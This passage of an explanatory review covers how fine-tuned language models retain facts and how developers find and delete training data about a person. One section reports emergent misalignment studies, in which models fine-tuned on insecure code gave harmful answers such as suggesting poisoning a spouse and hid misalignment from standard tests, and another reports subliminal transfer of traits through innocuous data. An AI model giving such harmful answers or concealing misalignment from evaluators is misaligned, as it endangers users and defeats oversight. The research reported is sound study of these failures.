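Much of the difference comes from what is measured. Suppose five tokens in a 100-token passage state its facts, and a paraphrase teaches the model those five as well as an exact copy would but nothing about the other 95. If every token counts equally, the paraphrase has 5 percent of the copy's effect on reciting the passage but the same effect on answering a question about the facts. Real tokens don't count equally, because a rare name is harder to predict than "the", but a paraphrase can still teach the model a fact without helping it much to recite the passage.

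Similar gradients don't imply strong verbatim memorization either. Suppose a paraphrase's gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the original's, while the gradients of unrelated texts have a similarity of 0.05 with it. The paraphrase would be easy to tell apart from unrelated text, as in Kazdan and colleagues' tests, but with gradients of equal length it would contribute only about a fifth as much as an exact copy to memorization of the original.

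Model size may explain some of the rest. Shilov and colleagues used a small model, and Hubble's paraphrases worked better in the eight-billion-parameter model than in the one-billion-parameter model. But Allen-Zhu and Li's model was even smaller. It answered almost every question after seeing the varied biographies many times and being fine-tuned on similar questions, so a small model can learn facts from paraphrases if it gets enough of the right kind of training.

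If larger models share more influence between texts with the same meaning, a paraphrase's exact-duplicate equivalent should rise with model size. None of these four studies tested that. Researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same paraphrases and measure gradient similarity, verbatim memorization and question answering in each.

In the meantime, a developer who wants to know whether the model can still produce the diagnosis after A is deleted should ask it questions that give only Tarrant's name, because paraphrases seem to strengthen the link between a name and the facts about it.

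### Facts learned in only one direction

A model that has learned a fact well enough to recall it in new wordings may still fail when the question is reversed. For example, a model that has learned "Alice's husband is Bob" often can't answer "Who is Bob's wife?", a failure known as the reversal curse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs a true inverse of the original statement. "Wilma Tarrant has epilepsy" doesn't imply that anyone with epilepsy is Wilma Tarrant, so a proper reverse question would be "Which Norwick bus driver stopped driving in March 2023 because of epilepsy?"

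The reversal curse persists in recent models, though changes to the training data can reduce it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on facts stated in one direction, and it answered almost no reverse questions. Adding statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no new information, raised the success rate to as much as 50 percent.

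Their analysis of a one-layer model explains the original failure. Learning to produce "Bob" after "Alice's husband is" strengthens the weights that lead from Alice to Bob. No training example requires the model to produce "Alice" when given Bob, so the weights that lead from Bob don't come to favour Alice over anyone else. The added statements make the model link each name to itself. The reverse links also become stronger in the simplest set of weights that satisfies both kinds of example.

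Other methods train a model to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that such training helps with reverse questions only if the model has to predict the entity the reverse question asks for. Even then, the model seemed to store the two directions of a fact as separate entries.

The order of words in a cluster therefore matters. Sentence A puts Tarrant's name before her epilepsy, whereas B begins "Epilepsy is the reason Wilma Tarrant" and trains the model to produce her name after the illness. If a developer deletes B and keeps A, the model might still answer questions about Tarrant's health but be less able to name her when asked about a driver with epilepsy. Deleting A and keeping B could have the opposite effect. Developers should therefore test a deletion with questions in both directions.

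A model can also recall a fact but fail to use it in questions that require reasoning. In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) fine-tuned a separate LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, on each user's personal facts. The models recalled the facts almost perfectly when asked directly but struggled with indirect questions, such as where a user should go for a heart check-up when the training data named her cardiologist. In a base model with 1.22 billion parameters, the adapters made indirect answers worse for 85 percent of users. In four stronger models already trained to follow instructions, the adapters improved indirect answers on average. A weak model might therefore state Tarrant's diagnosis but not use it when asked whether she could drive a delivery van, while a stronger model might use it.

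### Narrow examples that change unrelated answers

Alignment data can spread behaviour as well as facts. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning models on one narrow kind of bad answer made them give harmful answers on other subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. In the experiment, described in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the team fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. When a user then said she had had enough of her husband, one model suggested giving him muffins laced with antifreeze.

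After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent on a larger set. Without the fine-tuning, it almost never did. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the requests gave a harmless educational reason for wanting insecure code. Fine-tuning on a lot of code was therefore not enough to cause it.

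The 6,000 programs were not paraphrases of each other, but each one put the user at risk without a warning. The effect of this common element could add up over training, as the effect of a shared meaning does across paraphrases. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after narrow fine-tuning and found evidence of a shared change. The models' internal activations shifted in similar directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test prompts.

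Betley and colleagues also found that models trained on 500 distinct examples, repeated more often, gave fewer misaligned answers than models trained on all 6,000 for the same number of steps. This resembles the biography results. A model can fit a few repeated programs by memorizing them, but with thousands of different programs it gains more from learning what they have in common.

Later work suggests that a model's behaviour depends on more than the number of distinct training examples. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45 percent of its answers to 44 test prompts misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples hardly changed that rate, and training on a random 5 percent (about 295 examples) was enough to produce it. Training on the most influential 1 percent (about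 59 examples), repeated for the full number of training steps, produced most of the misalignment. Repeating the least influential 1 percent had little effect. Bad advice may need fewer examples than insecure code because it is closer in form to the test questions, many of which ask for advice.

Deleting any one of those examples would presumably have almost no effect, for the same reason that deleting one paraphrase leaves a fact in place. Even when Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of the data with the highest estimated influence, the rate of misaligned answers fell only from 45 to about 40 percent. Removing the fifth with the lowest estimated influence raised the rate to almost 55 percent, although every removed example contained bad advice. The most influential examples also differed between models.

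Researchers disagree about what the examples share. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compared the directions in which different datasets had changed Olmo's internal activations. Bad medical and bad financial advice produced similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.77, but medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. The second figure should be higher if every narrow dataset made the model more harmful in the same general way. The medical and financial data share a format, in which a user asks for advice, and the same study found that changing only the format of a dataset's prompts affected how much misalignment it caused. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. Further training seemed to reverse the effect quickly, but much of that apparent speed disappeared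 once they controlled for response length.

The effect also varies a lot between models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently when trained on insecure code, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. It usually appeared late in training, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping training early avoided the problem while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task. Later examples in a set of similar ones can therefore change a model's general behaviour even when they add little to its skill at the task.

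Checking that the behaviour is gone can be as hard as checking that a fact has been deleted. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that standard tests can miss this kind of misalignment. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations appeared aligned on the usual questions, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers when an added instruction set up a coding context, and did so more often when a higher proportion of their training data was insecure code. Tests after a deletion should therefore include both prompts that resemble the removed data and unrelated ones.

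### Influence without visible similarity

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, training data pass on a behaviour without showing any visible sign of it. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student acquired the trait, even though a search of those numbers for texts about cats would find nothing to delete.

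Cloud and colleagues found that this generally works only when the teacher and student start from the same base model, or from closely matched ones. The mathematics of a small training step helps to explain why. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting parameters and $\theta_0+\Delta$ the teacher's parameters after it acquires the trait. For a prompt $x$, let $J$ be the matrix that describes how small parameter changes affect the model's outputs. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student takes one step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by about

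$$\eta J^{\top}J\Delta.$$

The inner product of this change with $\Delta$ is

$$\eta\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\eta\|J\Delta\|^2\ge 0.$$

So the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's change, whatever the prompt is about, and it usually moves at least slightly in the same direction. This guarantee fails if the student starts from different parameters, because the difference between the two models' outputs then no longer comes from $\Delta$ alone.

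The formula does not establish whether the movement is large enough to affect behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect first grew and then shrank as the size of the LoRA matrices increased, and disappeared when training updated all of the model's parameters. The effect also depended heavily on the instructions that accompanied the prompts in training and testing. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the signal is not always specific to one trait, because related traits tend to transfer together.

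These results matter for deletion when a developer trains new models on text written by older ones. Suppose an older model learned Tarrant's diagnosis, and the developer deletes all four sentences about her but keeps that model's other outputs as fine-tuning data. If the new model starts from the same base, those outputs could in principle move it slightly towards the old one. But the experiments transferred general preferences and behaviour, and a single fact about one person would probably be much harder to pass on through unrelated text.

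## Finding the copies a deletion request covers

People who request deletion rarely list the training examples they want removed. Wilma Tarrant might send the developer a copy of sentence A, or only her name and a complaint that the model's output mentions her epilepsy. The developer then has to work out which training examples belong in the forget set.

The forget set depends on how the developer reads the request. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for removing the effect of the listed examples alone, here only A. It uses "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour or concept, with the listed examples serving as a sample of everything that taught it. Tarrant wants the model to lose her diagnosis, so she is asking for unlearning, and the developer also has to find A′, B and C.

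### Exact substring matching

An exact search looks for unchanged occurrences of a string in the training data. Reading terabytes of text for every request would be slow, so search tools build an index first. The usual index is a suffix array, which lists every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a search tool can find them with a few dozen comparisons, even among a trillion positions.

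The index is large but practical to build. Lee and colleagues built one for the 350 gigabytes of C4 in under 12 hours on a 96-core machine, and the index took up 1.5 terabytes. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a compressed index only 44 percent the size of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days on one machine. Counting a short phrase then took at most 0.4 seconds, and counting a 1,000-character phrase took up to 25 seconds.

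The results depend on which string the developer searches for. Searching for the whole of sentence A finds only exact copies. A rule that flags any shared run of 50 characters would also find A′, which shares more than 60 consecutive characters with A. OpenAI used that rule for GPT-4 and a 13-word rule for GPT-3, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The 13-word rule would miss A′, because its longest run in common with A is 11 words. Both rules would miss B and C.

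A search for "Wilma Tarrant" finds all four sentences. It would miss a text that calls her "Ms Tarrant" or "the Norwick driver", and would return her bowling scores and any news about a namesake. Even so, a name is probably the best first query for a request about a person. If somebody has reworded a novelist's passage, the novelist may have no such string to search for.

*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita et al., 2026) lets a search replace, insert or delete words instead of requiring an exact match. With a 21.6-terabyte index, it searched 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds for 95 percent of queries. It could find A′, but it follows the query's word order, so it would miss B, which starts with the illness. It also rates "gold medal" and "bronze medals" as fairly similar (0.62), so a loose setting might return sentences about a driver with diabetes.

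### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

MinHash finds texts that share many short phrases, wherever in the text those phrases occur. Leskovec (2024), in *Mining Massive Datasets*, explains the method in steps:

1. Cut each text into shingles, which are overlapping runs of $k$ words or characters. The Jaccard similarity $s$ of two texts is the number of distinct shingles they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two texts together.
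2. Put all possible shingles in a random order and note which of a text's shingles comes first. Two texts have the same first shingle with probability exactly $s$. Any shingle in the combined set is equally likely to come first, and it is first in both texts only if both contain it.
3. Repeat this with, say, 100 random orders. Each text now has a signature of 100 numbers.
4. Cut the signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers each. Two texts become a candidate pair if they agree on every number in at least one band.

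The last step is called locality-sensitive hashing. Two texts agree on a whole band with probability $s^r$, so they fail to agree on any of the $b$ bands with probability $(1-s^r)^b$. The probability that they become a candidate pair is therefore

$$1-(1-s^r)^b.$$

With 20 bands of five numbers, this gives:

| Jaccard similarity $s$ | Agree on one given band ($s^5$) | Become a candidate pair |
|---|---|---|
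| 0.8 | 0.328 | 0.9996 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.470 |
| 0.3 | 0.0024 | 0.047 |

This setting works well if the developer wants texts with a similarity of at least 0.8. It misses about one in 3,000 pairs with a similarity of 0.8, and it wrongly flags about one in 20 pairs with a similarity of 0.3, which a later check has to discard.

It works badly for Tarrant's record. With three-word shingles, A and A′ have 15 shingles each and share ten, so their similarity is $10/20=0.5$ and the search finds A′ only 47 percent of the time. Changing one word can break up to $k$ shingles, and a 17-word sentence doesn't have many to lose. Longer shingles make this worse:

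| Words per shingle | Similarity of A and A′ | Chance of finding A′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 96% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.37 | 13% |

B shares no three-word shingle with A, and C shares only "in March 2023", so the search would almost never find either. Lee and colleagues used five-word shingles and kept only pairs with a similarity above 0.8, which would exclude even A′.

The search can also find another person's record more often than a copy of the requester's. Suppose the employer wrote its case notes from a template, and the data also contain "Gordon Pell, 52, a bus driver in Norwick, stopped driving in March 2023 after doctors diagnosed epilepsy." This sentence shares 12 of 18 three-word shingles with A, so the search would find it 94 percent of the time, twice as often as A′. Pairs like this are common in web data. Lee and colleagues found two flight advertisements in C4 that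 differed mainly in their places and dates. A developer cleaning a dataset may not mind losing one of the two, but deleting every match to answer Tarrant's request would remove Pell's record by mistake.

The developer should cut long documents into passages before comparing them. If a 2,000-word report quotes A in full, the quotation makes up less than 1 percent of the report's shingles, so comparing the whole report with A would show little similarity. Length can also produce false matches. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (2023) found that SimHash, a related fingerprinting method, wrongly matched long documents, and looked for shared substrings instead in documents of more than 6,000 characters.

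Hashing avoids the need to compare every pair of texts. Leskovec calculates that a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, which would take five days to compare at a million comparisons per second. But a single deletion request requires only one comparison per training example. At the same speed, a developer could compare A with a million fine-tuning examples in a second, using any similarity threshold and without the risk that hashing would miss a pair. Hashing is more useful for pretraining data, or for sorting a dataset into clusters before any requests arrive.

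### Edit distance

Lee and colleagues convert edit distance, the measure that Shilov and colleagues used to count near-duplicates in SlimPajama, into a similarity score:

$$\text{EditSim}(x,x') = 1-\frac{\text{EditDistance}(x,x')}{\max(|x|,|x'|)},$$

where $|x|$ is the length of $x$ in tokens. Counting words for simplicity, turning A into A′ takes two edits, deleting "47" and inserting "her". The score is $1-2/17\approx0.88$, above the 0.8 that Lee and colleagues require. B scores only 0.12 and C 0.14, because their words come in a different order. Pell's sentence takes three replacements and scores 0.82, so it passes as well.

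The standard edit-distance calculation fills in a table with one cell for every pair of positions, about 300 cells for two sentences like A and a million for two 1,000-word documents. Lee and colleagues therefore compute it only for pairs that pass the MinHash filter. A and A′ would pass the edit check, but the filter would almost always remove them first. A developer comparing one short record with a fine-tuning set of short examples can skip the filter and compute the edit distance to every example.

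### Embedding similarity

An embedding search returns the training texts whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the record's, so it can find paraphrases that share few words with the record.

Embeddings also do better than hashing on ordinary copies with a lot of noise. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues, 2022) tested both on hand-labelled copies of news-agency stories in old American newspapers, where editors had shortened the text and scanning had introduced errors. On average, two copies had a five-word Jaccard similarity of 23 percent, and 19 percent of pairs had no ten-word run in common. On a scale where 100 means the clusters match the hand-labelled ones perfectly, hashing scored 73.7 and embeddings scored 91.5. Adding a second model to compare each article with its nearest neighbours raised the embedding score to 93.7.

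Filters miss many more copies when the text has been reworded. Spiesberger and colleagues found semantic duplicates of programming problems in Olmo 3's training data and ran standard filters on them. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9 percent of the duplicates for CodeForces, a set of competition problems, and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

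A high cosine similarity doesn't prove that two texts say the same thing, though. In the same study, only 60 to 85 percent of the pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates. Yang and colleagues explain that a high threshold misses paraphrases, while a low one returns texts that merely share a subject. They recommend retrieving the closest matches and having a strong language model check each pair. The developer should check well beyond the first match. For CodeForces, the closest match was a semantic duplicate for 28 percent of problems, but 76 percent had one in the top 100.

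Pell's sentence may well be closer to A than C is, so the checking model needs a precise question, such as "Does this text state or imply that Wilma Tarrant has epilepsy?" rather than "Is this a paraphrase?" The checking model can also miss matches, as Spiesberger and colleagues' checker did for 30 percent of the CodeForces pairs that people had labelled as partial matches. Yang and colleagues warn that only an embedding model trained on several languages can detect translations.

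Silcock and colleagues processed ten million articles in under 12 hours on one graphics processor. Spiesberger and colleagues took about two days to process 260 gigabytes of text on eight much faster processors. A developer who stores the embeddings does most of this computation only once, because each deletion request then requires only one new embedding.

| Search | A′ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
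| Exact, the whole of A | no | no | no |
| Exact, any shared 50 characters | yes | no | no |
| Exact, "Wilma Tarrant" | yes | yes | yes |
| MinHash, three-word shingles, $r=5$, $b=20$ | 47% chance | no | almost never |
| Edit similarity above 0.8 | yes | no | no |
| Embeddings, then a language-model check | very likely | likely | likely |

The entries for embeddings are estimates, because they depend on the embedding model and the threshold.

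### The corpus footprint of a song

A popular song is much harder to trace than a case note because people quote it in many places. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) introduced CleanSlate, a benchmark for requests to stop a model from reciting a work. It contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, mostly from the free online library Project Gutenberg.

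The researchers measure recitation by sliding a 200-character window over each work in steps of ten characters. They give the model the first 100 characters and calculate the probability that it continues with exactly the next 100. A passage counts as extractable if that probability is at least 0.001, or about one success in 1,000 tries. A typical request names 50 works, each with at least 5 percent of its passages extractable from the model. The aim is to make those passages unextractable without changing the model's recitation of all other works.

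Jha and colleagues call the documents and passages that could support a recitation the work's corpus footprint. They measured it by searching for exact runs of words from the work. For Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", they searched a collection used in the later part of Olmo 3's pretraining. Matching runs of five or more words covered 94 percent of the lyrics, and runs of 25 or more covered 56 percent. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics pages, these included a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob, a programming forum answer that used the song as filler text, and a review of a sandwich. A developer who deleted only the lyrics pages would miss most of these.

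A work's text can spread after its release, which Jha and colleagues call outward diffusion. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained the whole song in runs of at least 50 words, some of which occurred more than 10,000 times.

In inward diffusion, a new work includes language already in circulation, such as idioms, stock phrases and quotations. The Weeknd's "Red Terror" quotes a poem from 1910, so about 20 percent of its lyrics matched text in a collection that predates the song, counting only runs of seven or more words. Deleting everything that matches the song would delete copies of the poem, to which the songwriter has no claim. Tarrant's record has the same problem on a small scale, since many people's records could contain "after doctors diagnosed epilepsy".

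The footprint doesn't show which documents the model learned the text from. It counts only exact matches, so it misses paraphrases and translations, and a matching document may have had no effect. Two models trained before The Weeknd released "Drive" still gave high probabilities to parts of its chorus, because the chorus is repetitive and the prompt already contained nearly the same words.

Jha and colleagues then tested whether ordinary searches produce useful forget sets. Two of their searches used BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. Another looked for the longest exact matches. For comparison, they built a forget set from the passages the benchmark would test, which a developer facing a real request couldn't do. With each forget set, they ran the same approximate unlearning algorithm on six models.

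| Source of the forget set | Fall in extractable passages, requested works | Fall in extractable passages, works to keep | Average change on six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, pretraining data | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.5 points |
| BM25, later pretraining data | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.0 points |
| Longest exact matches | 21.6% | 26.2% | −0.4 points |
| The tested passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −5.5 points |

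On average, the searches reduced recitation slightly more for the works to be kept than for the works requested for deletion. Using the tested passages stopped nearly all recitation of the requested works, but it also stopped most recitation of the others and lowered scores on a set of difficult reasoning tasks by 16 points.

The searches only partly explain the weak results. In three of the models, the first BM25 forget sets reduced extraction by 10.5 percent with the original algorithm and by 98.2 percent with a different one. However, the second algorithm also removed 83.5 percent of the extractable passages in the works to keep. The first BM25 search also produced only about 2,400 to 3,000 passages per model, compared with 8,000 to 67,000 when the researchers used the tested passages, so the models had far more training on the tested passages. The team also searched Olmo 3's training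 data for all six models, but four of them came from other developers and may have learned the songs from other documents.

The retain set consisted of Wikipedia text, so nothing in the unlearning process directly protected the model's memory of other lyrics. This may explain some of the damage to other songs. A developer who finds Tarrant's cluster should therefore also add similar texts that must stay, such as Pell's record, to the retain set.

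### Starting from the unwanted output

Tarrant may not have a copy of A and may know only that the model reveals her diagnosis. *The forget-set identification problem* (D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo, 2025) considers requests of this kind. The requester supplies an unwanted set of examples, on which the model's output should change, and the developer supplies a wanted set, on which it should stay the same. The task is to find training examples such that retraining without them changes the output on every unwanted example and on as few wanted ones as possible.

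The problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best forget set. Retraining a model for each possible set would also take far too long. D'Angelo and colleagues instead give each training example $t$ an impact score $\alpha(t,z)$, an influence estimate for its effect on the output for $z$. They then look for the forget set $F$ that minimises

$$\sum_{t\in F}\sum_{w}\alpha(t,w)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{t\in F}\alpha(t,u)\ge T\ \text{ for every } u,$$

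where $w$ ranges over the wanted set, $u$ over the unwanted set, and $T$ is a threshold that the developer chooses.

They tested this on small images and on data about wine. In one test on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 images in ten classes, the unwanted set was 1,000 images from one class and the wanted set came from the other nine. After retraining, the model's answer changed on 99.9 percent of the unwanted images and stayed the same on 96.5 percent of the wanted ones. These figures were 55 and 66 percent after removing the nearest neighbours of the unwanted images, and 35 and 93 percent after removing the training images with the highest impact on the unwanted set.

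These results don't apply easily to a request about one person. The successful forget set contained about 19,000 images, roughly three times as many as the whole unwanted class. When the wanted set also included images from the unwanted class, the model changed its answer on only 70 percent of the unwanted images. Tarrant's request is closer to this harder case because the developer wants to keep similar records about other drivers.

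Near-copies can also make the search select too many examples, because it adds up scores for individual examples. In the earlier one-parameter model with five identical examples, removing all five lowers the fit by 0.833, but their influence-function scores add up to only 0.139. With a threshold of 0.5, the search would add unrelated examples to the forget set even though removing the five copies would be enough.

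D'Angelo and colleagues avoid that error by using representer points, a method that splits a model's prediction into one contribution per training example. Here each of the five copies contributes 0.167, and the contributions add up to the correct total. The scores are still wrong for part of a cluster. Four copies seem to meet a threshold of 0.6, because their contributions add up to 0.667, but retraining without them lowers the fit by only 0.333, since the remaining copy makes up for much of the loss.

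Influence scores are therefore more useful for finding one member of a cluster than for deciding how much of it to delete. If Tarrant supplies only the sentence "Wilma Tarrant has epilepsy", the developer might find B from the scores. The developer can then use B as the query for the text and embedding searches and put every confirmed copy in the forget set.

### Keeping track of where each example came from

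A developer can skip some searches if it records how it made the data. When a model rewrites example A to produce example B, the program that saves B can also save A's identifier. If someone later asks to delete A, the developer can find B by looking up that identifier, however different the wording. The identifier takes up a few bytes per example, and the lookup needs no similarity threshold.

Every later processing step has to preserve the identifiers. If a model rewrites B, the new text needs A's identifier too, and a text that combines several records needs the identifiers of all of them. Deduplication can break the link. Suppose a filter keeps A′ and discards A as a duplicate. When Tarrant asks for A's deletion, the developer finds no such row and may wrongly conclude that the training set never contained her record. The filter should add A's identifier to A′ when it discards A.

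An identifier can also refer to a person. In *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (2026), every training sample has the identifier of the person it concerns, and a request to forget someone selects all samples with that identifier. Such a request would find both A and A′, which staff filed separately, if both notes had Tarrant's staff number. A web document's address can serve a similar purpose. Xu and colleagues made document metadata searchable along with the text in Infini-gram mini, so a developer could look up everything from one website.

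Identifiers can't connect texts that have no recorded link. If the reporter who wrote C heard about Tarrant from a neighbour, no chain of copying leads from A to C. There is also no recorded link if a user pastes A into a chat and the conversation later becomes training data. A model that learned the diagnosis from A may also mention it in response to an unrelated prompt, and the program that saves the generated text would have no basis for attaching A's identifier.

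Some embedding models may also miss independent retellings. Silcock and colleagues labelled two articles as copies only if both came from the same original article, and they trained their model to separate different articles about the same event. That training suits a publisher tracing its own text, but in Tarrant's case it could move C's embedding away from A's. The developer would do better to use a general-purpose embedding model and also search for Tarrant's name.

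## Retraining without the deleted example

The most direct way to remove a chosen forget set is to train the model again without it. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines deletion by comparison with models trained without the deleted data, as Yoon and colleagues do, so full retraining meets their definition automatically. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining as the widely accepted "golden baseline" for unlearning.

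The comparison covers only the examples in the forget set. If Wilma Tarrant's developer lists only sentence A, retraining produces a model that never used A, but not one that lacks or withholds her diagnosis. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues go further and argue that retraining itself is insufficient when similar samples remain.

### Why a developer can't subtract an example

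The developer has to retrain a deep network because they can't work out how far A moved the parameters and move them back. Bourtoule and colleagues explain that each training step starts from the parameters that earlier steps produced, so an example used early affects every later step.

Chance in training also limits what anyone can verify afterwards. A model's parameters don't reliably show which data it was trained on, because the same data can produce different parameters and different data can produce the same ones. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore look for evidence of deletion in the training procedure, not in the finished model. Outputs are poor evidence too, because a correctly retrained model may still reproduce A after training on A′.

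### Removing memorized sequences and training again

Liu and colleagues measured how often a retrained model still produces text that somebody has removed. They used the GPT-2 architecture in four sizes, up to 2.8 billion parameters, and followed the same steps for each:

1. They trained a model from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens of web text from FineWeb-Edu.
2. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document. If it continued with exactly the next 25, they added the whole 50-token sequence to a removal list. The model with 1.6 billion parameters completed 151,598 sequences.
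3. They slid a 50-token window over the training data and deleted every window that matched the list. The exact filter required all 50 tokens to match. Stricter filters deleted a window if it shared any run of 20, 10 or 5 tokens with a listed sequence.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on the remaining data and gave it the same prompts.

The table gives results for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. The last column gives the calculated number of evenly spaced token changes that would get a copy of a 50-token sequence past each filter.

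| Shared run that triggers deletion | Training tokens deleted | Listed sequences the new model still completed | Changes needed to get past the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens (exact copies) | 0.05% | 40.1% | 1 |
| 20 tokens | 0.6% | 8.0% | 2 |
| 10 tokens | 1.6% | 2.6% | 5 |
| 5 tokens | 31% | 1.1% | 10 |

After exact filtering, the smallest model still completed 48 percent of its list, and the three larger ones completed 40 to 41 percent. Liu and colleagues had carried out the retraining that other methods try to imitate, so they conclude that unlearning alone may not stop a model from generating a particular text.

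The fall from 100 to 40 percent probably overstates the effect of the exact filter. Every sequence was on the list because one model had completed it, and a second model trained on the same unfiltered data would probably fail to complete some of them by chance.

The 40 percent applies to openings of web documents that a model had already memorized, and such texts tend to have many copies, so it is also not the chance that a record like Tarrant's would survive deletion. A private record that occurs once is less likely to be memorized at all. If a model did memorize it and the data contained nothing similar, exact removal would probably be enough.

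### Why the sequences survived

To find the source of the surviving completions, Liu and colleagues searched the training data for texts within 20 token edits of a surviving sequence. The search took so much computation that they ran it for only six sequences, two from each of the three weaker filters. All six had near-duplicates that the filter had missed. One of the six sequences quoted the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution. Other pages quoted the same clause with a different introduction or slightly different punctuation, so they shared no 50-token window with it.

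Many other survivors came from templates. A genealogy site used the same paragraph for every surname, and a study-guide site used the same citation format for every book. With one page deleted, the model could still learn the fixed wording from the rest of the site and copy the name or title from the prompt. A case note written from an employer's template could survive in the same way, but the model would need another source for any detail that wasn't in the prompt.

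Models could complete some sequences without having seen a near-copy. Those they still completed after the strictest filter included the alphabet, the ten times table and a list of consecutive dates in December, which any competent model can continue from the first few items. In three rough tests, predictable text made up a larger share of the remaining sequences as the filters became stricter. In one of these tests, GPT-2 XL, an older model trained on different data, completed a growing share of them. Liu and colleagues found no case in which a model had composed a distinctive passage without similar text or an obvious pattern to work from.

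For these reasons, no single match length can determine whether a text was in the training set. Requiring a long match misses lightly edited copies, which Shilov and colleagues found keep most of an exact copy's effect on memorization. Shorter matches find more copies but also flag unrelated text that shares ordinary phrases. The listed sequences contained about 7.6 million tokens in total, but the five-token filter deleted more than 10 billion. Going from ten tokens to five reduced the surviving completions by only 1.5 percentage points and removed another 29 percent of the training data. A single request would delete far less than a list of 151,598 sequences, but it would involve the same trade-off.

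Even the five-token rule can fail in both directions. If we count words instead of tokens, B and C share no five-word run with A, so a model could learn the diagnosis from them even though the rule would treat A as absent from the data. Conversely, a model that completes the ten times table may never have seen that particular page. Liu and colleagues built fine-tuning sets that shared no run of a chosen length with a target text, and models trained on them could still reproduce the target text.

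They suggest treating a collection of similar sequences as the unit of membership. For Tarrant, that would mean asking whether the training data contained her cluster, not whether it contained sentence A. Someone would still have to decide how similar a text must be to belong to the cluster.

### The replication on OLMo 2

*Train Once, Answer All* repeated the exact-filter experiment in September 2025 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 210 billion tokens. The researchers collected 50-token sequences that a late checkpoint of an existing model, OLMo-2-1B, could complete from the first 25 tokens. They sampled 1,000 of these, replaced every piece of training data that contained one, and trained a new model. The same run included nine other experiments, so they checked that none of those had reintroduced a sampled sequence.

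The new model still completed 74.4 percent of the 1,000 sequences. This is higher than Liu and colleagues' 40 percent, which may be partly because many of the memorized sequences were software licences and other boilerplate that exist in many slightly different versions. The training set was also six times as large, which leaves more room for near-copies. The replication didn't test the stricter filters.

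The share of sequences that OLMo-2-1B, which had trained on them, could complete varied during training and was highest at the checkpoint the researchers had used to choose them. This supports the suspicion that some of the fall after a deletion is ordinary variation between models. A developer who wants to know what a deletion achieved should therefore compare the new model with several models trained on the full data, if the budget allows.

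### Sharded training

Retraining is also expensive. One run of Liu and colleagues' 1.6-billion-parameter model took about eight days of computing on an H100 graphics processor, and that model is tiny by current standards. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost by arranging the training so that each example can affect only part of the system. They call the method SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

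1. **Sharding.** The developer divides the training set into separate parts called shards, with each example in only one.
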